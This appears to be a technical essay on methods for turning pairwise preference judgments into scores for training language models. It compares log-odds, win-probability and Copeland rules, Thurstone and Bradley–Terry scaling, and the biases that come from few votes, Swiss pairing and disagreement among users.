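| 0.1 (more confident) | 0.881 | 0.700 | 0.040 | 0.379 |

The winner changes from D to B to A as the judge's confidence changes, although the judge always favours the same side of each pair. When confidence is low, win probabilities rise almost linearly with log-odds, so the score behaves like mean log-odds. Extreme confidence makes every win count almost the same, so the score behaves like the Copeland score.

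Changing the temperature doesn't change how mean log-odds or Copeland ranks the responses, and it doesn't change their advantages after normalization. But mean log-odds is still the most sensitive to an error on a single lopsided pair.

Qian and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why a Bradley–Terry fit to plain winners sometimes ranks texts better than a fit to the judge's probabilities. The fit to probabilities has to reconcile contradictory magnitudes, whereas the fit to winners uses only the direction of each preference. When every pair counts equally, the fit to probabilities gives the Borda ranking and the fit to winners gives the Copeland ranking. Using only directions is safer if the magnitudes are unreliable, but it has the same weakness as majority labels on close pairs.

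Judges may also differ in confidence, in which case plain averaging gives the most confident judge the most influence. Qian and colleagues propose a Bradley–Terry model that gives each judge its own scale and fits the scales and scores together, without human labels. The model outperformed plain averaging on benchmarks of generated text, and the fitted scales closely tracked how often each judge produced cycles.

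### Different rules on the same judgments

None of the training experiments above compares mean log-odds, mean win probability and Copeland on the same verdicts. The closest tests rank a fixed set of items.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking rules to 20 language models on four mathematics contests of 30 problems each, with each model attempting every problem 80 times. It compared every ranking with the order of the models by average accuracy, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation averaged between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the contest, and between 19 and 34 rules reproduced the accuracy order exactly.

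That is weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter for preference judgments. In these data, one model beats another on an attempt if it solves the problem and the other doesn't, so its wins minus its losses equal the difference in the number of correct attempts. If ties count as half a win, every win probability is 1/2 plus half the difference in accuracy. Strong stochastic transitivity then holds, and all three scores must rank the models by accuracy.

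*Joint Consistency* gives an example in which the aggregation rule determined whether the correct answer was selected. Six solutions to a contest problem gave five different answers, one of them correct. A knockout eliminated the correct answer in the second round because the judge gave it only a 40% chance against a wrong one. A rule that combined all the pairwise probabilities with a separate score for each solution selected the correct answer. One example can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the risk of a single knockout, where one bad verdict eliminates a response.

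In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated judgments of 100 items with known values. Counting wins over complete rounds of all 4,950 pairs recovered the values better than fitting a Bradley–Terry model to randomly chosen pairs, which needed about 20,000 comparisons to match it. The methods differ in both pair selection and scoring, but a Bradley–Terry fit would also rank items by their number of wins if every pair were compared equally often, so the advantage in ranking must come from the choice of pairs.

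## What psychometric scaling says about the distances between scores

Ranking a fixed set of items uses only the order of the scores, but the optimal policy also depends on the distances between them. The distances are harder to justify than the order. If one response wins 75% of its comparisons and another wins 99%, it isn't obvious how much better the second is. Psychologists faced this problem a century ago, when they tried to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting.

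### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He supposed that each time a person looks at an item, it produces an impression somewhere on a psychological scale. Impressions of an item vary around a typical value S with standard deviation σ, here called the item's spread. The item with the higher impression at the moment of comparison wins.

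If the impressions of two items follow normal distributions, their difference normally does too. Its mean is S₁ − S₂ and its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where r is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgment. Item 1 wins when the difference is positive, which has probability

P = Φ((S₁ − S₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Solving for the distance gives Thurstone's law:

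S₁ − S₂ = z(P) · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here z is the inverse of Φ. It is 0 at 50%, 0.67 at 75% and 2.33 at 99%.

The correlation r can be positive, because a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both items, or negative, because a very good item can make the one beside it look worse.

If every pair has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than pairs, so Thurstone listed five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. With one correlation for all pairs, five items are enough, since they give ten equations for nine unknowns. Case V is the simplest. It assumes that r is zero and that all spreads are equal, and it takes the common spread as the unit:

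S₁ − S₂ = √2 · z(P).

Thurstone considered this good enough for coarse measurement, but warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test.

### Averaging normal scores

To place one response y on the scale, average the Case V equation over all the responses as opponents, including y itself, for which z is 0. If the values S are set to average zero, the result is

S(y) = √2 · (the average of z(P(y ≻ y')) over opponents).

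This is the general score from earlier with Ψ = z. It undoes a normal link in the same way that mean log-odds undoes a logistic one, and the two transforms are almost proportional except at the extremes:

| P | z(P) | Log-odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 6.91 | 2.24 |

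In the four-response table, D still has the highest mean z, 0.90 to B's 0.47. Its lead is smaller than under mean log-odds, and to stay ahead it would need to beat C at least 96.3% of the time, rather than 95.3%.

Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that this customary average is the least-squares estimate derived earlier. He also showed that the method only needs the correlations to be equal, not zero. If they all equal r, the standard deviation of the difference is σ√(2(1 − r)) for every pair, so a different r only changes the unit of the scale.

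That is harmless for one set of items, but preference training covers many prompts with a single τ. Suppose the responses to one prompt are all paraphrases, and a judge's impressions of them have a correlation of 0.95. A true gap of 0.2 then produces a 74% preference, which corresponds to a gap of 0.89 under Case V. If the impressions are uncorrelated, the same true gap produces a 56% preference, and Case V gives the correct gap. Training would treat small differences between paraphrases as if they were more than four times as large.

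Kaiser and Serlin (1978), in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, used the same method to rate twelve college football teams, scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1. If every team had played every other, the ratings would have been Copeland scores on a different scale. They note that they could have used points margins instead, and that choosing the appropriate difference can be hard.

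### Why win probabilities compress the scale

A response that already wins 98% of its comparisons can gain at most two percentage points, however much it improves. Equal steps in quality therefore produce smaller and smaller changes in mean win probability toward either end of the scale.

The table shows this for five responses that satisfy Case V exactly, with qualities one spread apart:

| Quality | Mean win probability against the other four | Against opponents of quality 0 | Against opponents of quality 4 |
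|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.084 | 0.500 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.274 | 0.760 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.726 | 0.983 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.916 | 0.998 | 0.500 |

Against the other four responses, the compression is mild, with outer steps of 0.19 and inner steps of 0.23. Against weak opponents, the first step is 0.26 and the last is only 0.015, and against strong opponents this pattern reverses. The normal-score average rises by exactly 1 per step against any of these opponents, as long as comparisons of a response with itself are included.

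With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy for mean win probability gives the best response 86% of the time if the opponents are the other four, 41% if they are all weak and 91% if they are all strong. The judges and the ranking of the responses are the same in all three cases. When the opponents are weak, the policy gives the two best responses almost equally often.

Both IPO and training on win rates keep this compression. A Bradley–Terry fit largely removes it by stretching the ends of the scale.

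Compression matters little when no preference is very lopsided. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses the choices of 303 students in Vienna between six European universities for a semester abroad. The most lopsided pair, London against Stockholm, split 86% to 14%, counting ties as half. London's lead over Paris, the runner-up, is 43% of the range on Thurstone's scale and 41% of the range in mean win probability. Both methods rank the universities in the same order.

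One could also defend the compression. If the aim is to satisfy as many judges as possible, an improvement from 98.3% to 99.8% is small. It equals the improvement from 50% to 76% only on the latent scale, which Thurstone called an artificial construct and defined as the spacing that makes a single observer's impressions normally distributed.

### Comparing scaled scores with direct ratings

Asking people for ratings directly is one way to test whether the distances between scores mean anything. In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018) compared scaled pairwise judgments with mean opinion scores, the average of the numbers viewers assign to each item, and found a strong linear relationship. According to Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, the same work showed that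 scaled scores track the ratings more closely than vote counts do. When every pair has equally many judgments, a vote count is proportional to mean win probability, so this is evidence that undoing the curve from score differences to win probabilities recovers something people can also report directly.

Direct ratings are an imperfect standard of comparison, though, because, as Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out, raters' scales differ between people and between sessions. One well-known set of image ratings came from seven sessions, each with a different kind of distortion, and its makers needed eight further experiments to put them on one scale. Judging image quality also differs from judging chat responses, since viewers usually have a good idea of what a perfect image would look like.

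In Zerman and colleagues' study, the linear relationship between scaled scores and ratings varied by content. Adding comparisons between different contents strengthened that relationship and reduced the uncertainty of the scaled scores. Ordinary preference datasets lack such comparisons because judges compare only responses to the same prompt. The lack of a common zero across prompts does not harm training, but without a common unit, the same τ penalizes the policy more heavily on some prompts than on others.

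Scaling also depends on disagreement among judges, so Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider the method suitable only for differences small enough that judges' answers vary. They set their unit so that a distance of 1 corresponds to a 75% preference and a distance of 2 to 91%. For wider ranges, they suggest showing judges two pairs and asking which pair differs more.

Graded verdicts are another way to measure wide gaps. In the cumulative models that Cattelan reviews, each answer, such as "slightly better" or "much better", corresponds to an interval on the latent scale. If everyone prefers y to y' but half only slightly, the estimated gap is still finite. But people use the grades differently, and some never use the extreme ones, so the model may have to estimate separate intervals for different groups.

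### Responses that divide opinion

Case V assumes that every response has the same spread. A joke or a blunt answer may have a much larger spread, because some people love it and others dislike it.

Suppose such a response has mean 1 and spread 3, and all its opponents have mean 0 and spread 1. With no correlation, the difference has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, so the response wins Φ(1/3.16), or 62%, of its comparisons. With a spread of 1 it would win 76%. Case V converts the 62% into a lead of √2 · 0.316 = 0.45, less than half the true lead of 1. The Bradley–Terry model errs in the same way, fitting a reward gap of 0.51 instead of the 1.15 it would fit to a 76% win rate.

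Mosteller, who called this problem an "aberrant standard deviation", found that if one item has an unusual spread, the usual solution misplaces that item but spaces the others correctly relative to one another. Each item's score is an average over its comparisons, and an ordinary item faces the unusual one only once. In that comparison, its score still moves in proportion to its true position, so all the gaps between ordinary items shrink by the same factor. With five items, one of them with a spread of 3, they shrink by 11%. The unusual item has the wrong conversion factor in every comparison, which pulls its score towards the average of its opponents. A divisive response therefore looks closer to average quality than it is.

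Sometimes it is impossible to detect the error from the judgments. In the example, the divisive response beats each opponent 62% of the time, and the opponents split evenly among themselves. A response with mean 0.45 and spread 1 would produce the same win rates, so Case V fits them perfectly.

Unequal spreads can also change the ranking. For example, the divisive response and a new one with mean 0.7 and spread 1 might both face three ordinary responses with mean 0. A 54% majority prefers the divisive response to the new one, but the new one has the higher mean win probability (0.63 to 0.60), mean log-odds and mean z. Only Copeland ranks the divisive response first. In Thurstone's model with normal impressions, P is above one half exactly when the first item has the higher mean, whatever the spreads, so Copeland ranks the responses by their means.

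That protection depends on the judges' impressions being normally distributed. Thurstone thought this a safe assumption for a group of judges unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against" parts of an item. Suppose the divisive response still has a mean of 1 and a spread of 3, but half the judges have impressions centred on 3.83 and the other half on −1.83, each with a spread of 1. The response then wins only 55% of its comparisons with ordinary responses, which gives it a lead of 0.17 under Case V. If the two groups differ in size, the response with the higher mean can lose most of its comparisons.

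### Estimating the spread

The obvious remedy is to estimate each response's spread along with its mean. Thurstone's Case III does this by assuming zero correlations, and it needs at least four items. His Case IV replaces the square root with a linear approximation that works when the spreads are similar, and he expected it to be the most useful in practice. *A Least Squares Solution for Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons* (Gulliksen, 1951) extended the least-squares approach to unequal spreads.

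Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Their reward model outputs a mean r and a spread s for each response. They show that pairwise judgments alone can't fully determine these values, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number, changes no preference probability. Thurstone fixed the scale by taking one item as the zero point and its spread as the unit. Doing the same here would give each prompt its own unit, because judges never compare responses to different prompts.

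Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of a "yes", then

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z(q₁) − z(q₂)) and r = t₁ + s · z(q₁).

With thresholds at 0 and 2, for example, a response with mean 1 and spread 3 would exceed the lower threshold 63% of the time and the higher one 37% of the time. With a spread of 1, it would exceed them 84% and 16% of the time. The labels therefore distinguish two responses that have the same mean but differ in how much people disagree about them.

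On four datasets with split votes, the method improved both the reward models and the policies trained on them. The estimated spreads are harder to interpret. Another reward model or a judge gave each response a single score, and two fixed thresholds determined the label from that score. Such a label doesn't vary from person to person, so the estimated spread may partly measure how hard the label is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

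### Can data distinguish a logistic link from a normal one?

Both links have a plausible justification. If an impression is the sum of many small independent signals, it is approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of many signals, it can follow an extreme-value distribution, and the difference between two such impressions is logistic, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

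In *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, Stern (1990) showed that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models belong to one family. In this family, two players score points at random, each at a steady rate, and the first to reach k points wins. When k = 1, the probability of winning follows Bradley–Terry. As k grows, the time each player needs is a sum of more random waits, and the model approaches Thurstone's.

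Distinguishing Bradley–Terry from Case V takes a lot of data. Suppose 75% of judges prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds and predicts that 90.0% prefer A to C, while Case V adds the normal scores and predicts 91.1%. Even if the first two percentages were known exactly, it would take about 2,700 judgments of A against C to reduce the standard error to half the difference between these predictions. If the first two preferences are 90%, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%, and about 700 judgments would be enough. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. It cites Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), among other work.

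Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test of whether comparisons fit a given link. It fits the model to half of the data and measures how far the fitted probabilities are from the preferences in the other half. They applied it to a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers, starting with the five most frequent chatbots and adding more, up to 21. Both links fitted small groups well. With 21 chatbots, the result exceeded the rejection threshold in about 60% of random splits of the data, compared with about 10% for small groups.

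Neither link fit the data, so changing from one to the other would not have helped. Makur and Singh also kept track of which answer came first, and neither model allows for position bias, so that bias may account for some of the misfit. Their test can also detect smaller deviations when there are more chatbots, if the number of comparisons per pair stays the same.

Thurstone argued that only one shape of distribution could give consistent distances, and that demonstrating which one would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. The normal and logistic links are so similar that, for moderate preferences, it hardly matters which one a developer inverts, but the choice matters more for extreme preferences. On the normal scale, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% covers the same distance as one from 50% to 78%, rather than one from 50% to 91% as on the logistic scale.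 Few datasets have enough judgments per pair to show which link is right.

### When quality has several dimensions

No choice of link helps if the distances from A to B and from B to C don't add up to the distance from A to C. Mosteller noted that they usually don't when the items differ in more than one respect.

In the earlier example with helpfulness and safety, judges preferred Y to W, Z to Y and Z to W in 80% of judgments each. Under Case V, each preference corresponds to a distance of 1.19, so the distance from W to Z should be 2.38, which corresponds to a 95% preference. The actual preference is well below that, at 80%, even though the preferences contain no cycle. Cycles can also occur, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk attribute natural ones to items with several aspects, when different aspects decide different comparisons.

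Mosteller devised a test for such failures. It converts each observed and fitted preference share into an angle, the inverse sine of its square root in degrees, and computes

χ² = n · Σ(θ_fitted − θ_observed)²/821,

where n is the number of judgments per pair. The conversion gives every share roughly the same sampling error, whose variance is 821/n. With k items, the test has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent loops around which the distances could fail to add up. A large value shows that Case V is wrong but doesn't identify the reason, which could be several dimensions, unequal spreads or the wrong link.

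More general versions of Thurstone's model allow several dimensions. *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, by Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, describes models in which the correlations between items can take any pattern or come from a few underlying factors. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) estimates similar correlations between chatbots. These models can describe the judgments better than a single scale, but training a policy still requires one number per response, so developers would have to decide how much each dimension should count.

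## Errors from few votes, one-sided pairs and adaptive pairing

Most of the examples so far used exact preference probabilities, but a real dataset has only a few votes per pair. The resulting sampling noise causes different errors in the three scores. The estimated mean win probability is right on average, estimated log-odds are too extreme, and estimated Copeland scores make close pairs look closer to ties than they are.

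### What n votes do to each score

Suppose n people, chosen independently, vote on a pair, and k of them prefer y. The vote share k/n equals P on average, with a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). An average of unbiased estimates is also unbiased, so the estimated mean win probability is correct on average even with one vote per pair. (The votes must come from different people. Ten verdicts from one annotator estimate that annotator's preference, not the population's.)

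Log-odds are biased because their curve isn't straight. Above 50% it gets steeper, so a vote share that is slightly too high raises the log-odds more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers them. The average error is approximately half the curve's second derivative times the variance of the vote share:

bias ≈ (2P − 1)/(2nP(1 − P)).

This bias is positive above 50% and negative below it, so it pushes estimates away from zero. At P = 0.9 with 20 votes it is 0.22, a tenth of the true log-odds of 2.20. The formula leaves out unanimous votes, whose log-odds are plus or minus infinity. Because the votes could be unanimous in either direction, the average estimate is strictly undefined for any number of votes.

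Majority verdicts have the opposite problem. If 55% of people prefer y, a majority vote among 20 of them picks the wrong response about a third of the time, counting ties as half. On average, y then gets 0.67 of a win instead of the full win it would get if everyone voted. Reducing the error rate to 5% would take about 270 votes.

The table shows all three kinds of error for 20 votes.

| P | Standard error of vote share | True log-odds | Outward bias of log-odds | Chance of a unanimous vote | Chance of a wrong majority |
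|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | under 0.1% | 33% |
| 75% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.07 | 2.20 | 0.22 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 4.60 | formula fails | 82% | under 0.1% |

These errors can change the winner. In the four-response table, A has a perfect Copeland score because it beats each of the others 55% of the time. With 20 votes per pair, A's estimated score averages 0.67 and B's averages 0.71, because chance is less likely to reverse B's wins. A's average overtakes B's only at roughly 35 votes per pair.

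For mean log-odds, lopsided pairs are also the noisiest, yet the score gives all pairs equal weight. With n votes, the variance of an estimated log-odds value is about 1/(nP(1 − P)), which is 25 times as large at P = 0.99 as at P = 0.5.

### Half votes, clipping and priors

A standard fix adds half a vote to each side, so the estimate becomes log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)). The result is always finite, and the fix removes most of the outward bias when both sides usually get some votes. At P = 0.9 with 20 votes, the average estimate is 2.18, and the true value is 2.20.

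But for unanimous pairs the result depends on how many people voted. A 10–0 result becomes log-odds of 3.0 and a 100–0 result becomes 5.3. The larger sample is better evidence of a lopsided preference, but a score that rises with the evidence partly measures the number of votes. In the four-response table this decides whether B or D comes first:

| Votes per pair | B's average estimate | D's average estimate |
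|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.80 | 2.10 |

D's score depends on its 99.9% win rate over C, and even 100 votes can't establish a preference that strong. If some prompts have more votes than others, the repair also widens the gaps between scores on those prompts, so a single τ lets the policy move further on them.

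Clipping instead puts a fixed limit on the log-odds. The number of votes no longer affects a unanimous pair at the limit, but the choice of limit can decide the winner. With exact probabilities, D leads B if the limit is above 3.01, and B leads D if it is below.

Some researchers discard unanimous pairs, which removes the clearest preferences. With five votes per pair at P = 0.9, 59% of pairs are unanimous, and the log-odds estimated from the remaining pairs average 1.17, about half the true value.

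Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found both kinds of bias in 1,000 simulated experiments with true scores of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. On their scale, a distance of 1 means that the higher-scored item is preferred 75% of the time. Maximum likelihood estimation spread the scores too far apart, because a unanimous vote puts no upper limit on a distance. Dropping the unanimous pairs made the distances too small.

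Their remedy is a prior that favours distances typical of the dataset. To build it, they calculate how likely each pair's votes would be at every possible distance, after replacing any unanimous result with the nearest one that isn't unanimous. They average these curves over all pairs, add a small constant so that large distances remain possible, and multiply each pair's likelihood by the result. The prior reduced the bias and improved accuracy, especially with few observers. A different prior, which assumed normally distributed scores, gave much narrower confidence intervals but introduced a large error, so narrow intervals alone are poor evidence that a prior is working.

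Splitting ties into half votes had a similar effect in their simulations. The confidence intervals shrank, but so did the estimated distances, because observers who would have leaned slightly towards one option now counted as undecided. Splitting ties is an error only if the aim is to recover a latent scale, since mean win probability, as defined here, counts a tie as half a win.

### Stretching the limits of a Bradley–Terry fit

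Another option is to limit the fitted rewards rather than the log-odds of each pair. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) analysed a maximum-likelihood fit that keeps every reward between −B and B in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*. They assumed that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the true rewards lie within those limits, and that each pair among d items has k votes.

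Even with the correct limit, the fit is biased. An item whose true reward is B can't get an estimate above B, so its average estimate is too low. In their simulation with 25 items and five votes per pair, the fit underestimated the best items and overestimated the worst. They proved that the largest bias of any item is at least of order 1/√(dk).

Using a slightly wider limit, A, in the fit reduces this bias. For any fixed A above B, the largest bias is at most of order 1/(dk), apart from a logarithmic factor, and the mean squared error still falls at the best possible rate, 1/k. The bias shrinks because the wider limit lets the outward bias from the log-odds curve offset the inward bias from the limit.

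Two responses are enough to show the difference in rates. Suppose their true rewards are 1 and −1, a gap of 2, and compare limits of 1 and 2:

| Votes | Average fitted gap, limit of 1 | Average fitted gap, limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.78 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 1.89 | 2.04 |

With 20 votes, the two errors are about the same size but in opposite directions. Collecting five times as many votes roughly halves the error under the tight limit and cuts the error under the wide limit to a fifth.

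In practice nobody knows B, so Wang and colleagues recommend estimating it generously. Regularization also makes a neural reward model's rewards less extreme, but the theorem doesn't cover such models.

### One label per pair

Preference datasets are an extreme case of few votes. In one dataset used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), most comparisons have a single labeler and only a small subset have several.

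With one vote per pair, majority labels give only a noisy Borda ranking, and mean log-odds give the same ranking. Adding half a vote to each side gives every win log-odds of 1.10 and every loss −1.10. A response that wins a share w of its comparisons therefore has mean log-odds of 1.10 · (2w − 1), which ranks responses by w.

One vote per pair is the best design for estimating mean win probability. Suppose we can collect 20 votes on comparisons involving response B in the four-response table, with opponents drawn at random from the other three types. The standard error is 0.107 with twenty opponents and one vote each, but 0.136 with four opponents and five votes each. Using more opponents averages out variation from the random draw as well as noise in the votes. The other two scores need repeated votes on the same pair, so a dataset designed for one score can be a bad fit for another.

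Single labels are also often wrong about which response is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates how often a label favours the better of two responses sampled from the same language model. The rate depends on the square of the annotators' skill multiplied by the variance in the responses' quality. If that product is 1, about 67% of labels are correct, and if it is 10, about 84% are. Greater variation in quality can therefore improve labels as much as greater annotator skill can.

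A reward model compensates for having few votes per pair by pooling votes across pairs. With K responses and n votes per pair, it can use all K − 1 of a response's comparisons to estimate that response's reward, while a general preference model estimates each pair's preference from that pair's n votes alone. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows that pooling lowers the error bound by a factor of order √K if a single reward per response can represent the preferences. Otherwise, pooling leaves an error that more votes won't remove.

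### Why adaptive pairing stretches the scale

Comparing a very good response with a very bad one gives little information, because the result is nearly certain. Many tournaments therefore use Swiss pairing, which starts with random pairs and then matches contestants with similar numbers of wins.

Adaptive pairing can add error because earlier votes determine which responses meet. Suppose four equally good responses enter a Swiss tournament in which coin flips decide every comparison. In the second round, the two winners meet and the two losers meet. If each win counts as log-odds of 1.10, a least-squares fit to the two rounds puts the best and worst responses 1.92 apart on average. With random second-round pairs and no rematches, the average is 1.51. The true distance is zero, so both are too large. Swiss pairing makes the error worse because a lucky response gets its second win against another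 first-round winner.

Researchers in education noticed this in comparative judgement, where examiners compare students' essays in pairs instead of marking them one at a time. They usually report the scale separation reliability,

(V − E)/V,

where V is the variance of the estimated scores and E is the average squared standard error. It is meant to be the share of the variance that reflects real differences. If adaptive pairing raises V from 2 to 5 while E stays at 1, the reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 although nobody has learned anything more about the essays. In simulations, Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, obtained values above 0.8 even from random data.

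Random pairing doesn't remove the problem when data are scarce. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) simulated randomly paired comparisons and concluded that using fewer than 24 per item will probably overstate the variance of the scores. It recommends at least 41 per item for a trustworthy reliability estimate. Few preference datasets have nearly that many comparisons for each response.

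Split-halves reliability is another common measure, according to Kinnear, Jones and Davies in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. Researchers divide the judgments in two, fit scores to each half and check whether the scores agree. Under adaptive pairing, each half would need its own schedule, because in a single tournament the results in one half would affect which pairs were compared in the other.

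### When the usual penalty fails

A penalty on extreme scores should counteract the stretching, but the most common one in educational research works poorly for adaptive data. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated 20 rounds of judgments on 100 items whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2. All four penalties they tested gave good estimates with random pairing, but three left the scores much too spread out when the pairing was Swiss.

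The penalties work by adjusting each item's number of wins before the Bradley–Terry fit. The common one adds

0.3 · (1 − 2 · observed win share),

which takes a little from items that win often and gives a little to those that lose often. But a strong item in a Swiss tournament faces other strong items, so its win share may be close to one half. An item with 12 wins out of 20 loses only 0.06 of a win.

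The most successful penalty, the α-adjustment, replaces the observed win share with the item's average predicted win probability against all the other items. If that average is 95% for the same item, the adjustment is 0.27 of a win. The penalty is equivalent to adding a tiny fraction of a win to both sides of every possible pair, including pairs that nobody compared.

Hamilton and Tawn also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which examiners judged 150 English exam essays, once with adaptive pairs and once with random ones. The table shows the standard deviation of the fitted scores. The combined data also include further comparisons among 20 of the essays.

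| Penalty | Random pairs | Adaptive pairs | Combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.60 | 1.52 |
| Common penalty | 1.56 | 3.76 | 1.45 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

The combined data have more than twice as many judgments per essay as either main study, so they best indicate the true spread. Without a penalty, the adaptive scores are about three times too spread out. For a language model, stretching all scores uniformly by that factor would have the same effect as dividing τ by three. Yet the reported reliability was higher for the adaptive data alone than for all the data together.

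No single α suits every case. A value of 0.5 worked best for the adaptive essays but shrank the scores too much under random pairing. Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose estimating the bias by simulation:

1. Fit scores to the real judgments.
2. Treat those scores as the truth and simulate the whole tournament many times, keeping the real first-round pairs and letting the pairing rule choose the rest.
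3. Fit scores to each simulated tournament and average them.
4. Subtract from the original scores the amount by which this average differs from them.

In their tests, this brought the bias close to zero under both kinds of pairing, whichever penalty they started with. The method requires knowing the exact pairing rule. Users of a commercial assessment platform may not know it, but a developer who schedules comparisons between model outputs would.

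### Swiss pairing for model outputs

Swiss tournaments are common in work on language models. *SABER-Math* (2026) uses one to compare 150 documents, with a model as the judge. *PsychePass* (2026) ranks models as therapists in four Swiss rounds, and reports that this is about twice as efficient as comparing all pairs and produces very similar rankings.

Those results concern the order of the contestants, whereas the bias affects the distances between them. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, also found in simulations that Swiss pairing recovered scores well for 16 or more items. They measured recovery by correlation, which does not change when all the scores are stretched uniformly, and by the error left after rescaling the estimates to match the true scores. Neither measure would detect the inflation that Hamilton and Tawn found.

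The risk is greatest when a tournament has few rounds and someone uses the fitted distances. *HumorRank* (2026) combines adaptive Swiss pairing with a maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit, but it compares models over a set of prompts, so each pair of models can meet many times. A tournament among eight responses to one prompt might have only three rounds. Swiss pairing then always produces win counts of 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, even if the judge picks winners at random, so their spread is no evidence that the responses differ.

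Raw win shares avoid the stretched fit, but they depend on how strong each response's opponents were, as in the earlier example with missing comparisons. Swiss pairing pulls the shares towards one half because it repeatedly matches responses of similar strength, so they no longer estimate mean win probability against the intended opponents. Fitting a model and averaging its predictions over those opponents is an alternative, but the result then depends on the model being right.

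Developers can limit the feedback between votes and pairs by making some of the pairs random. In Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulations of human feedback, the mixture that did best on average used random pairs for the first half of the rounds and Swiss pairs for the second. Developers can also choose close pairs using information from outside the tournament, such as scores from an existing reward model. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated a case where the order of the items was known in advance. For the same number of judgments, comparing only neighbours gave estimates that were about as accurate as comparing all pairs, and more stable. The votes played no part in choosing those pairs, so a lucky win could not lead to a stronger opponent.

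## What the scores measure when people disagree

Developers might want a model to give the response with the highest utility, or benefit, averaged over its users. None of the three scores reliably identifies that response, and in general no method can identify it from pairwise judgments alone.

### A grant that most users don't need

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effects of hidden context (here, each user's family income) with a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly, but low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

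Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2 units, but the response that mentions the grant wins only 20% of judgments, so all three scores rank it second of the two responses.

The trouble isn't only that majorities can be wrong about average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training can depart from average utility even when the majority favours the response with the higher average in every pair. For example, suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, with these utilities:

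| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, and the order by average utility is the same. But B has a higher Borda score than A (0.7 versus 0.6) because everyone prefers B to C.

### Borda as an average of percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula that explains the difference. If people always choose the response with the higher utility for them, then

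Borda(y) = the average over people i of F_i(u_i(y)),

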